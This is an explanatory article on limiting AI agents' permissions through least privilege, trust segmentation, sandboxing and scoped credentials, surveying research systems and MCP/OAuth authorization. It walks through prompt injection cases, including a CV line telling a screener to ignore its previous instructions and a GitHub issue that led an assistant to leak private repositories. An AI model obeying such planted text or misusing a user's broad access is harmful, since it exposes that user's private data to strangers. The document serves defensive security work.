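# Least privilege, trust segmentation and environment isolation for AI agents

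## What are least privilege, trust segmentation and isolation?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and makes tool calls to complete a task, such as answering emails or changing code. Least privilege, trust segmentation and environment isolation limit what an agent can reach, and so limit the harm when it makes a mistake or acts on instructions from the wrong person. Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current job needs. Trust segmentation means dividing a system according to how much each part and its inputs can be trusted, and controlling what passes between the parts. Environment isolation means restricting the files, network, processes and secrets that code run by the agent can access.

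The ideas come from computer security, where engineers developed them for machines that many people shared. They are harder to apply to agents, because an agent chooses its next step by reading text, and strangers may have written some of it.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, called the harness. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop. The harness takes input from a user and has the model generate either a reply or a tool call, which is a request that software outside the model carries out. If the model generates a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model produces a reply. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic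 Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary in a file. To fulfil that one request, the agent may search the user's email, retrieve messages and write to the disk, and the model chooses these steps.

The model can reach the mailbox only through a tool. The mail server accepts the tool's request because it comes with a credential, which is a token, key or password that lets its holder use the permissions attached to it. A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource, and a credential's scope is the set of permissions it carries. The person, program or agent that receives permissions is a principal. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority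 as every operation on every resource that the agent can cause, whether directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. A user may intend the agent to use one mail folder while its effective authority covers the whole account.

### Prompt injection

The user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of every page and message the agent's tools fetch reach the model as one run of text. Anyone who can write part of that text can try to steer the agent. In a prompt injection, the agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The news site The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The system may follow that line as a command instead of reading it as part of the CV.

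The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from December 2025, that current remedies for prompt injection all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. A model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. The NCSC therefore thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated (quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*). It contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that runs text from a web form as a database command and that developers know how to stop.

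Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a coding assistant can be made to leak a user's private data. The assistant worked with GitHub, a website where developers keep code in public or private repositories. It connected through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Researchers at the security company set up repositories for the demonstration, in which the user asked for a summary of the open issues in a public repository. Issues are bug reports or requests, and anybody can post one on a public repository. One of them contained an instruction to publish the user's private repositories, and the assistant copied private data into a pull request, a proposed code change, that anyone could read. The GitHub server had no bug and the tools were genuine. The assistant could reach the private data because, as heise online's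 *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, the server uses the user's own account.

Parkinson and colleagues quantified how far the assistant's access exceeds what its task needs. A classic personal access token with GitHub's "repo" scope gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and lets it use them on any repository open to the user. Summarising the issues requires only two read-only tools in one repository.

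### Four principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computers that several people use at once. Four of them matter most for agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder gave accidents and errors as the main reason for the rule. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. The principle applies equally to an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake and one that follows a stranger's instruction.

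Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permitted things tends to block something legitimate, so somebody complains, while an error in a list of forbidden things tends to let something through without anybody noticing in normal use. For example, if an assistant's token names the repositories it may read, it will not cover a private repository that the user creates later. If the token instead relied on a list of repositories to avoid, the assistant could read the new one until someone added it to the list.

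Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object against the rules, not only the first. This requires a reliable way to identify where each request came from, which a single run of text does not provide. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice but complete mediation had not.

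Separation of privilege means requiring two keys instead of one, as a bank's safe-deposit box does, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to gain access. For an agent, the second key is often a person who confirms each tool call. Claude Desktop, the application in the GitHub demonstration, asks for this confirmation by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, so tool calls run without a person's approval.

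Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a designer should re-examine any design that violates one. They also saw that permissions are harder to manage when they change. An owner who withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it must either leave the file exposed for a while or disrupt that person's work. This problem arises constantly with an agent whose permissions must change as it moves from task to task.

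### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

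The user's request succeeded because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy considered adding checks to the compiler but found none that worked. A list of forbidden names would need a new entry for every new sensitive file, and some users had good reason to write in that directory. The compiler drew authority from both its own licence and the user's, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler can write only to that file on the user's behalf.

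The GitHub assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because it holds the user's permissions while a stranger's text directs how it uses them. NCSC therefore recommends that developers think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". According to The Record, the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. That seems right for the model itself, which cannot reliably separate one author's requests from another's, but it is less convincing for the software around the model. A credential that covers only one repository works much like Hardy's capability, since an assistant with no other credential cannot leak private repositories outside it, even when confused.

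### The three controls in the GitHub case

Least privilege limits what the token permits. If the user replaces the broad token with a fine-grained one that can only read, and only in the one repository, the instruction still reaches the model, and the model may still request a private repository, but GitHub denies the request. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that such a token would have prevented the attack. They also note a drawback: the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. The narrow token avoids over-granting, which is giving a task permissions it does not need, but it soon under-grants by withholding permissions that later tasks do need.

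Trust segmentation has no fixed technical definition. Christodorescu and colleagues describe "trust boundaries" that keep untrusted data away from decisions about what an agent does next, and "trust layers" that rank instructions by their source. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, divide the agent itself. In their design, a persistent agent keeps the user's profile and has no direct contact with the outside world. A short-lived agent receives only the data that one task needs, exchanges messages with outside services through a firewall that checks each one, and ends with the task. Here, the term covers any such division with a control on what passes between the parts. The strength of that control depends heavily on whether it is separate software or the model's own training.

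In the GitHub case, an agent with no access to anything private and no means of publishing could read the issues, then pass a summary through a filter to an agent with wider permissions. Invariant Labs suggests a simpler rule of one repository per session. Once the assistant has used the public repository, a call to any other fails. An ordinary token cannot enforce this rule because it allows or refuses each operation regardless of earlier ones. The rule therefore protects even users who need access to both repositories, provided they can do the work in separate sessions. Neither arrangement guarantees an accurate summary, since the agent that writes it still reads the stranger's text.

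Environment isolation has the simplest mechanism of the three. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a computer with a register that holds the lowest memory address a program may use and the number of locations beyond it. The hardware checks every memory reference against these values, and only a supervising program can change them. The equivalent for agents is a sandbox, an execution environment that enforces confinement, usually combined with limits on egress (network traffic leaving the sandbox).

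A sandbox helps least in the GitHub case, because the private repositories are on GitHub's servers and the leak goes out as ordinary GitHub traffic. A sandbox that lets the assistant use GitHub also lets the leak through, unless it checks which repository each request concerns. If the issue had instead led the assistant to run a program on the user's laptop, the GitHub token's scope would not have protected the laptop's files. The sandbox's restrictions would have determined whether the program could read those files or send them anywhere.

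### Four difficulties with agents

Christodorescu and colleagues examined what happens when engineers apply the older principles to agents, and found four problems. The first concerns the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for a security rule to hold. In a conventional system, it consists of hardware and operating-system code that behave predictably. In many agents, it also includes the model, which behaves probabilistically. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a gatekeeper that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time. That may be enough to guard against accidents, but not against an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attackers can improve their odds by searching for inputs that look harmless but still cause a violation. Randomness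 is the smaller part of the problem, because a developer who made the model always give the same output for the same input would still have no proof of how it behaves on new inputs.

The right policy also changes with the task. An Android app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and an analyst can check them against the code. An agent has no fixed program to analyse, only a request in ordinary language. Suppose a user asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. Within the user's session, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write. Something has to work out the new policy when the agent's context already holds text from the issue page, which an attacker may have written. Clearing the context first is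 secure, but the agent loses the information it had gathered.

Complete mediation needs a checkpoint, but the line between an agent's decisions and actions is often too blurred to show where the checkpoint belongs. If an agent creates a pull request through a tool call, a checkpoint can check the operation and the repository. If the agent does the same job through a browser, it produces clicks and keystrokes, and rules about those are brittle. A broader rule such as "publish nothing private" captures the intent, but there is no obvious place in the software to apply it. Christodorescu and colleagues cite one solution, ceLLMate, a sandboxing framework for browser agents that checks the HTTP messages sent from the browser to websites, since these show what the clicks do.

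The last difficulty is that an agent often should act on instructions it finds along the way. An agent could not use a tool without letting the tool's documentation change what it does. An agent summarising one issue may discover that the issue depends on another and rightly summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such cases from harmful prompt injection by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Web browsers manage a similar problem, with scripts that a page loads from elsewhere, by tracking each script's source and limiting what it can reach. Agents mostly lack both safeguards. Even a perfect ban on following instructions in fetched text would not be enough, because a misleading example in a tool's documentation can distort a call that the agent was going to make anyway.

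Permissions partly avoid this last problem. A token limited to one repository lets the assistant follow a reference to another issue there and stops it from fetching private code from other repositories, without anyone having to classify either piece of text. The drawback is that the token can also stop the assistant from following a legitimate reference to an issue in a different repository.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not an enforced control

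A developer could tell the assistant in its prompt never to read private repositories while working on a public one, but this wouldn't reliably prevent the attack, because the model's input also contains the malicious issue and its output depends on both. Developers can strengthen the rule by training models to give the system's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's over anything in tool data. Christodorescu and colleagues class this training as a best-effort heuristic because researchers have repeatedly got past it. Invariant Labs ran its demonstration in May 2025 on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model with extensive safety training, and the model still leaked the data. Later models may fail less often, but an attacker needs to succeed only once.

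An enforced control runs in software outside the model. GitHub compares the token with the repository in the request and refuses access, and no wording in the prompt or the issue can change that. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat the model and everything in its context as potentially adversarial, and look for guarantees that hold whatever the model does. Prompt rules and training still help by making bad requests rarer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises reducing both the risk and the impact of prompt injection, and considering whether a language model suits the job at all if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

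Enforcement works only if every route by which the agent can act passes through the check. Parkinson and colleagues call this their most demanding assumption. A credential inside a tool, or a token that a tool server has kept, gives the agent permissions that bypass the check.

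## How can an agent be given only the permissions its task needs?

To turn a task into an enforced set of permissions, a developer or a program lists the operations the agent could perform, decides which of them the task needs, writes a rule that permits only those, and has software outside the model check each tool call against the rule. Checking the calls is ordinary engineering, but deciding which operations the task needs is much harder, because the task is stated in a sentence of ordinary language that rarely names them.

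### Counting permissions in the GitHub case

In the worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, the GitHub user has 50 repositories and the broad token allows roughly 40 tools. That gives 40 × 50 = 2,000 combinations of a tool and a repository, 800 of which involve the 16 writing tools. Summarising the issues requires only two of these combinations, so the token allows about a thousand times as many as the task needs. The count is rough, since it assumes that every tool works on one repository at a time and treats all combinations as equally dangerous.

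A developer can reduce the 2,000 combinations of tool and repository by limiting either one. Removing the 16 tools that can write leaves 1,200 combinations. Keeping only the two tools that the task needs leaves 100, some of which still give access to private repositories. Keeping all 40 tools but only one repository leaves 40, which protects the private code but still lets a stranger's instruction change the public repository. Only a rule that names both the tools and the repository reduces the number to two.

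An argument is a value that the agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as which repository to use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists arguments as one of five levels at which a developer can apply least privilege. The others are which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, how much data the tool returns to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Restricting arguments matters most when a single tool can do almost anything. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) tests its permission system, CapScope, on a coding agent with four tools, which read files, write files, edit files and run shell commands. A list of permitted tools rules out very little once it includes the shell tool, so CapScope also has to recognise what a command does, for example that "grep" and "ls" only read.

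Many developers build agents with ready-made frameworks, which tend to let them limit only which tools an agent has. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of several frameworks, which did not authorise each call by default. An assistant built with such a framework could have only the two GitHub tools it needs and still use them on the wrong repository.

### Fixed lists, roles and tasks

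The simplest rule is a fixed allowlist, which a developer writes once and the harness applies to every task. It suits an agent with one job. If an assistant only summarises issues in one repository, the two combinations can stay on its list permanently. A general assistant's list has to cover everything that any of its tasks might need, so each task also runs with permissions that only other tasks need.

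Companies usually limit employees by role, and an agent can have a role too. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) treats the role as an upper bound and sets a narrower limit for each task inside it. An agent with the role "DataReader" could never send a message, even if its plan mistakenly included that step. Before the agent reads any outside material, a planner writes out the steps and names one tool for each. If the first step is to add up costs and the second is to email the total, the agent has only the calculator during the first step, so no text it reads then can make it send an email.

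CrewAI, an agent framework, already lets a developer attach a list of tools to a task, which overrides the agent's own list. If the developer leaves the task's list undefined, the agent keeps all its tools. This is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, and a developer who forgot to set the list would see no error. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends starting with no permissions and enabling each action explicitly. It also recommends that permissions expire when the task ends, or after a set time where that is not feasible.

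Third-party code can also give an agent more permissions than its task needs. Skills are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 of them and confirmed that 6,590, or almost 10%, contained actions beyond what the user's task called for. Its tool constrained those actions, which cut the number that ran by 89% while legitimate tasks still finished. Limiting permissions by role would miss many such cases, because an action can fall within an agent's role but be unrelated to the current request.

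### Progent: a language model writes the rules

Nobody can write rules by hand for every request a user might make. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules and ordinary software enforces them. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow the tool that sends Slack messages only when the recipient is "alice". The software checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns an error message so that the agent can try something else. An organisation can also add its own fixed rules, and no task rule can permit what those forbid.

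In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email, because nothing else about the task is known yet. The list asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. A model therefore proposes a new policy that adds tools for reading email and posting to Slack, and later narrows the Slack rule to the user's own account. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The software blocks that call because no rule allows the agent to send email, and the agent then posts the summary.

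The model that proposes new policies also reads untrusted text, so an attacker may fool it. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one using an SMT solver (a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) rather than a language model. If the new policy allows no calls that the old one didn't, it takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval, so the model can't expand the agent's permissions on its own, though approving additional permissions during a task creates other problems.

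Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data that tools return. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, which has ten scenarios and five attack templates. The agents completed their legitimate tasks about as well with Progent as without it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, powered the agents and wrote the policies.

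For these tests, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every expansion. That makes the result more impressive in one respect, but it also means that the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to it. The fall in successful attacks shows how well GPT-4o judged what each task needed. Most of that fall came from the first policy, which the model writes before reading any outside text. That policy alone brought the attack success rate on AgentDojo down to 2.5%.

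The AgentDojo tests also let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. This is reasonable when the harm comes from sending or paying, but in the GitHub case, reading a private repository was half of the attack. Progent would have blocked that read only if someone had classed private code as sensitive or the policy had named the repository.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because an update based on a malicious tool result may loosen the limits. The approval requirement prevents the limits from being loosened silently, but it does not help when the approver always agrees. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. For example, if an agent may buy any of ten products, an attacker can steer it towards their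 own product without any call violating the policy.

### MiniScope and Conseca

MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues, starts from the permissions that online services already offer. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application part of the access to an account, and divide that access into scopes. Some scopes contain others. For example, permission to read and write a calendar includes permission to read it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope orders the scopes by containment and then chooses a set with an integer program, a calculation that finds the best combination of yes-or-no choices. In a simple version, each scope s has a weight c(s) and a variable x(s) that equals 1 if the agent receives the scope and 0 otherwise. The program minimises the sum of c(s)x(s), provided that the chosen scopes cover every operation the task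 needs.

The costs matter because there may be no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose one scope covers issues and code in a single repository, while another covers only issues in all 50. Either would let the assistant summarise the issues, but neither contains the other. Whoever sets the costs is judging whether it is worse to expose one repository's code or the issues in the other 49. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope does not establish whether its lowest-cost set is the only one.

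The same ambiguity affects tests of whether agents choose less privileged tools. One such benchmark, ToolPrivBench, excludes scenarios in which human reviewers cannot tell which of two tools is more privileged. Parkinson and colleagues report that in the 544 scenarios that remain, 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough. This is a good reason to have something other than the agent choose its permissions.

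*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes Conseca, by Tsai and Bagdasarian, as generating a policy each time the agent attempts an action and checking the action against it. CapScope instead predicts a permission ceiling for the whole task before the agent has seen any repository text or tool output. Writing the policy later gives the policy writer more information about the task, but it also makes it more important to control what the policy writer reads, because by then the agent may have fetched text written by a stranger.

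### Hiding tools until the task needs them

Progent blocks a forbidden call after the agent attempts it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) instead proposes hiding a tool from the agent until the task needs it, a method called risk-aware causal gating. Each tool has a description listing the facts it requires and produces, its risk level, and any authorisation it needs. The software searches for a chain of tools that leads from the current facts to the user's goal, and shows the agent only the next tool in the chain. A risky tool stays hidden until the authorisation is in place.

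If a user asks for a summary of Dana's email about the budget, the chain of steps is search, read and summarise, and the software never shows the agent the tool for sending email. If the user asks the agent to reply to Dana, the software reveals that tool once a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If no trusted step can supply the authorisation, the software keeps the tool hidden and requests outside help.

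The search also weighs risk against length. A chain's score is the sum of its tools' costs plus λ times the sum of their risks, where a low-risk tool counts 0, a medium one 1 and a high one 4. A larger λ makes the software favour longer, safer chains over shorter, riskier ones. When Iyer and Babu set λ at 0.5, the software chose shortcuts that the gate blocked, and half of the tasks that needed an authorised risky action failed. Every task finished when λ was 1 or higher.

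Iyer and Babu built a benchmark of 182 tasks and 100 tools, with simulated tool results. Eighty of the tasks make a risky tool tempting before it is authorised. They attacked each of these with three versions of an injected instruction, for 240 attacks in total. They first tested a simple program that obeyed every injected instruction if it could see the necessary tool. With all the tools visible, every attack succeeded. Showing only tools whose requirements were met reduced the success rate to 75%, and showing only the next tool in the chain, without regard to risk, reduced it to 25%. With the full method, no attack succeeded and every task still finished. Seven commercial and open models showed the same fall from 25% to zero. The full method used about 17% more text per task, because it sometimes added a confirmation step.

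The zero mainly shows that the gate worked as designed, because an agent cannot call a tool that the software has withheld. The 25% also reflects how Iyer and Babu built the benchmark, since 20 of the 80 tempting tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. They acknowledge that they wrote the tasks, risk levels and attacks themselves and have not yet tested the method on an independent benchmark. Each task also came with its goal already expressed as facts for the software to reach. In ordinary use, something would have to derive that goal from the user's words, which is the hard second step.

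The method depends on injected text being unable to forge the authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let it do so, the success rate of attacks went back up to 25%. The method also doesn't restrict how the agent uses a tool once the tool is visible. In the benchmark, reading Dana's email can confirm the recipient from verified metadata, which lets the agent send email just after it has read whatever an attacker put in the message. A Progent rule that fixed the recipient would stop a reply to the wrong address, and the two methods could work together.

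### Noyan's measurement of over-granting and under-granting

A permission system must do more than stop attacks, because refusing every request would also stop them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. Without running an agent, Noyan compared the permissions a system would grant for each task with the minimum the task required.

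One design grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The first is a fixed limit for the agent's department. The second is a classifier, a small model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. The third is a set of rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests in the same task.

The data consist of 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments, each labelled with the fewest permissions the task needs from a list of 15. A language model generated the tasks and labels from a written company policy. An independent expert relabelled tasks and agreed almost perfectly with the model's labels, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.967. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

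He weighted the permissions by risk. Four count 3 points each, eight count 2 and three count 1, so an agent with all fifteen has an exposure of 31 points. On average, the department limit alone removed 27.9% of this exposure, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. The department limit is a more realistic starting point than all fifteen permissions, and the classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under that limit.

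The classifier alone removed 84.2% of permissions but left 21% of tasks without at least one permission they needed. Adding the department limit raised the removal rate by only 0.2 percentage points, and it did so by taking away permissions that two tasks needed, which brought the share of under-granted tasks to 23%. The removal rate counts every removed permission as an improvement, even if a task needed it, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. Noyan therefore advises reading it together with the under-grant rate, the share of tasks missing a permission they need.

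By his figures, little room was left for improvement on this measure. With the classifier alone, the average task kept 4.89 points of exposure, of which 0.53 were unnecessary. The tasks needed the permissions that made up the other 4.36 points, so a flawless system could have removed only about 86% of the original exposure. Missing permissions were a much bigger remaining problem than excess ones.

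Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard that the system had to meet before a real company could use it to block tasks. The system had to under-grant fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a macro-precision of at least 0.90. Macro-precision is the share of grants that were correct, calculated for each permission and then averaged. He tested six settings of the classifier, which is a fine-tuned version of the language model RoBERTa-large. He also tested six settings of Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model from Anthropic that received only a few examples.

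| Classifier and setting | Tasks under-granted | Macro-precision | Unnecessary exposure per task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, recommended | 21% | 0.915 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa-large, strictest | 27% | 0.941 | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa-large, loosest | 16% | 0.832 | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, main comparison | 11% | 0.842 | 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 22% | 0.895 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 10% | 0.697 | 2.88 |
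| Noyan's standard | below 10% | at least 0.90 | none set |

No setting met both conditions. Noyan came closest to a general improvement by using a fixed allowlist, instead of the classifier, to decide whether a task could send email outside the company. Macro-precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and under-granting fell from 21% to 18%.

He attributes the remaining errors mainly to permissions that are too coarse. "Read the database" covers both harmless and highly sensitive records, and this permission accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted over-granting. Splitting it by sensitivity would probably reduce that over-granting. Coarseness explains the under-grants less well, since he found them spread almost evenly over twelve permissions.

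The rules against combinations added nothing to the other two checks, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then tested the rules without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it. They reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission of the forbidden pair, but lost it because the department's limit also included the other. Noyan suggests blocking a task only when it tries to use the second permission, but has not yet tested this.

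Combinations can also form across several agents, and none of the three checks examines these. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. The paper proposes mapping which agents can influence one another, either by writing to something another agent reads or by communicating directly, and reviewing their permissions together. The proposal is theoretical, but any method that sets permissions one task at a time has the gap it addresses.

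### Is it feasible?

Noyan concludes that agents can feasibly be given least privilege for each task. Companies assign permissions by role, he argues, because giving employees new permissions for every task took too long, but an agent's task arrives as text that software can read in a fraction of a second. His results support one part of this argument, that choosing permissions for each task takes little computation. His classifier has 355 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and trained in about 14 minutes on one modest graphics processor, but it matched Claude Haiku on a combined measure of over-granting and under-granting.

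They give less support to the claim that such a system is accurate enough. The under-grant rate was 23% on only 100 test tasks, so the true rate could be between about 16% and 32%, and the small sample cannot explain why the system missed the standard. Real work could easily be harder, because one language model wrote all the tasks from one tidy policy and the same six departments appear in training and testing. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier may have memorised what each department usually needs, and suggests testing it on a department it has never seen. Until then, the safest use is what he calls observe-only, where the system records a mismatch but lets the task continue, so under-granting doesn't block work but the system no longer provides protection.

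The 15 permissions are also broader than the rules in the GitHub case. They distinguish reading email from sending it, but not one mailbox from another. A classifier of this kind could reduce the assistant's 40 tools to two, but both would still work in all 50 repositories. Progent's rules are finer, but Shi and colleagues measured attacks and completed tasks, not how closely the rules matched the minimum permissions each task needed. No one has yet shown low rates of both over-granting and under-granting at the level of individual resources.

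Another difficulty is that the classifier assumes the task description is trustworthy. Noyan calls reliance on the classifier his strongest assumption, because it will grant too many permissions if an attacker has influenced the description. All 600 of his tasks are legitimate, so they don't test this case. Trusting the description is reasonable when a user types the request directly. In the GitHub case, the user asked for a summary of issues, and the classifier would have finished before the stranger's text arrived. Trusting the description is much less safe when one agent writes the task for another, or when software creates a task from an incoming email.

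A trustworthy task description can also be incomplete. "Carry out the to-do list in Alice's email" doesn't mention Slack, even if an item on the list requires it. A classifier that reads only this sentence must either guess at a broad set of permissions or withhold one the agent will need. Progent first allows a search for the email and expands the policy later, so someone has to decide whether to approve a change prompted by outside text.

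## How should an agent hold and pass on credentials?

An agent needs a credential that carries the permissions its task requires. In the GitHub case, the assistant used the user's own credential, so GitHub attributed all of the assistant's actions to the user. How an agent holds its credential determines whose name appears in the logs and whether an attacker who misleads the agent can also steal its access.

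### The user's identity or the agent's own

An agent can use its user's identity, so every service it calls treats it as the user. It can also have its own account, as a new employee would.

An agent that uses its user's identity can do only what that user can do. If Dana cannot open the payroll folder, neither can her agent. But Dana's access covers her whole job, which is far more than one task needs. An agent with its own account starts with no permissions, and an administrator adds them. If that agent serves a whole department, it can become a confused deputy, where an employee who cannot open the payroll folder gets the agent to open it for them.

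Borrowed identities also make logs less useful, because a deletion appears under Dana's name whether she or the agent chose it. VentureBeat reports on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance and Aembit, which sells identity management for software. It found that 68% could not tell agents' activity from people's in their logs, and 43% used shared service accounts for agents. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. If several agents share one, the log shows that an agent acted but not which one.

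Sharing credentials also makes it hard to revoke one agent's access alone. If an agent shares a token with the user's other tools, cancelling the token stops those tools too, and cancelling a shared service account stops every agent that uses it. An administrator can disable an agent's separate account without affecting anyone else. AWS's *Design principles*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity, with minimal privileges and new credentials for each session.

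A token can also name both parties, as in "this agent, acting for Dana". The service can then require both that Dana is allowed to open the folder and that the agent is allowed to do this kind of work. The log records both names, and the company can withdraw the agent's access without changing Dana's. This avoids the main weakness of each of the other arrangements, but it requires an issuer that can produce such tokens and services that can process them.

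### One delegated call

OAuth already lets a user authorise a program without giving it a password. The program receives a token that lists the scopes the user approved, such as "files:read". MCP uses OAuth for servers that the agent reaches over the web.

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to summarise a repository's issues through such a server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (July 2026), the current version of the rules, sets out the steps. The assistant's client, the software that talks to the server, first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, and its reply should list the scopes the request needs. The client then finds the authorization server, which issues tokens, and opens its approval page in Dana's browser.

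If Dana approves, the authorization server sends the client a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client must also present a secret it created at the start, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it. The client has to name the server the token is for, and an authorization server that supports this feature ties the token to that server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens because a leaked copy soon stops working.

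The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server must check that the token is still valid, that the issuer made it for this server, and that its scopes cover the request. The server must not pass Dana's token on to GitHub. To fetch the issues, it needs a separate token from GitHub's authorization server. Otherwise one token would work in several places, and anyone who stole it from the least secure one could use it in the others.

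GitHub then applies its own rules. If the repository's owner removed Dana last week, GitHub refuses the request even though Dana approved it and every token is valid. The model takes no part in these checks.

The access granted is only as narrow as the scopes. A scope such as "files:read" specifies a kind of operation but no particular file. If the MCP server's first refusal doesn't list any scopes, the client requests all the scopes that the server advertises. Under the rules, that list should contain only the minimum for basic use, but a careless developer could put every scope on it.

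### What the standards leave open

Authorization is optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges text directly with the client should not use MCP's authorization process and should instead take its credentials from its environment. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) reports that GitHub's and Grafana's official servers read a ready-made token from an environment variable to access their companies' services, while Stripe's took a secret key on the command line. peteski22 attributes this to a gap in the rules, which forbade servers to forward a client's token but gave no standard way to get another one.

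Token exchange, an OAuth extension, could fill this gap. A program sends the authorization server the token it received, and can add one that identifies itself. The server returns a new token for a different service, and can make this token narrower than the original. The new token can name Dana as the user and the MCP server as the party acting for her. The two services need an agreement beforehand, because GitHub has no reason to accept a token from an unknown issuer. In May 2026, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) reported that a request to add explicit support for such exchanges to MCP was still open and that companies were improvising.

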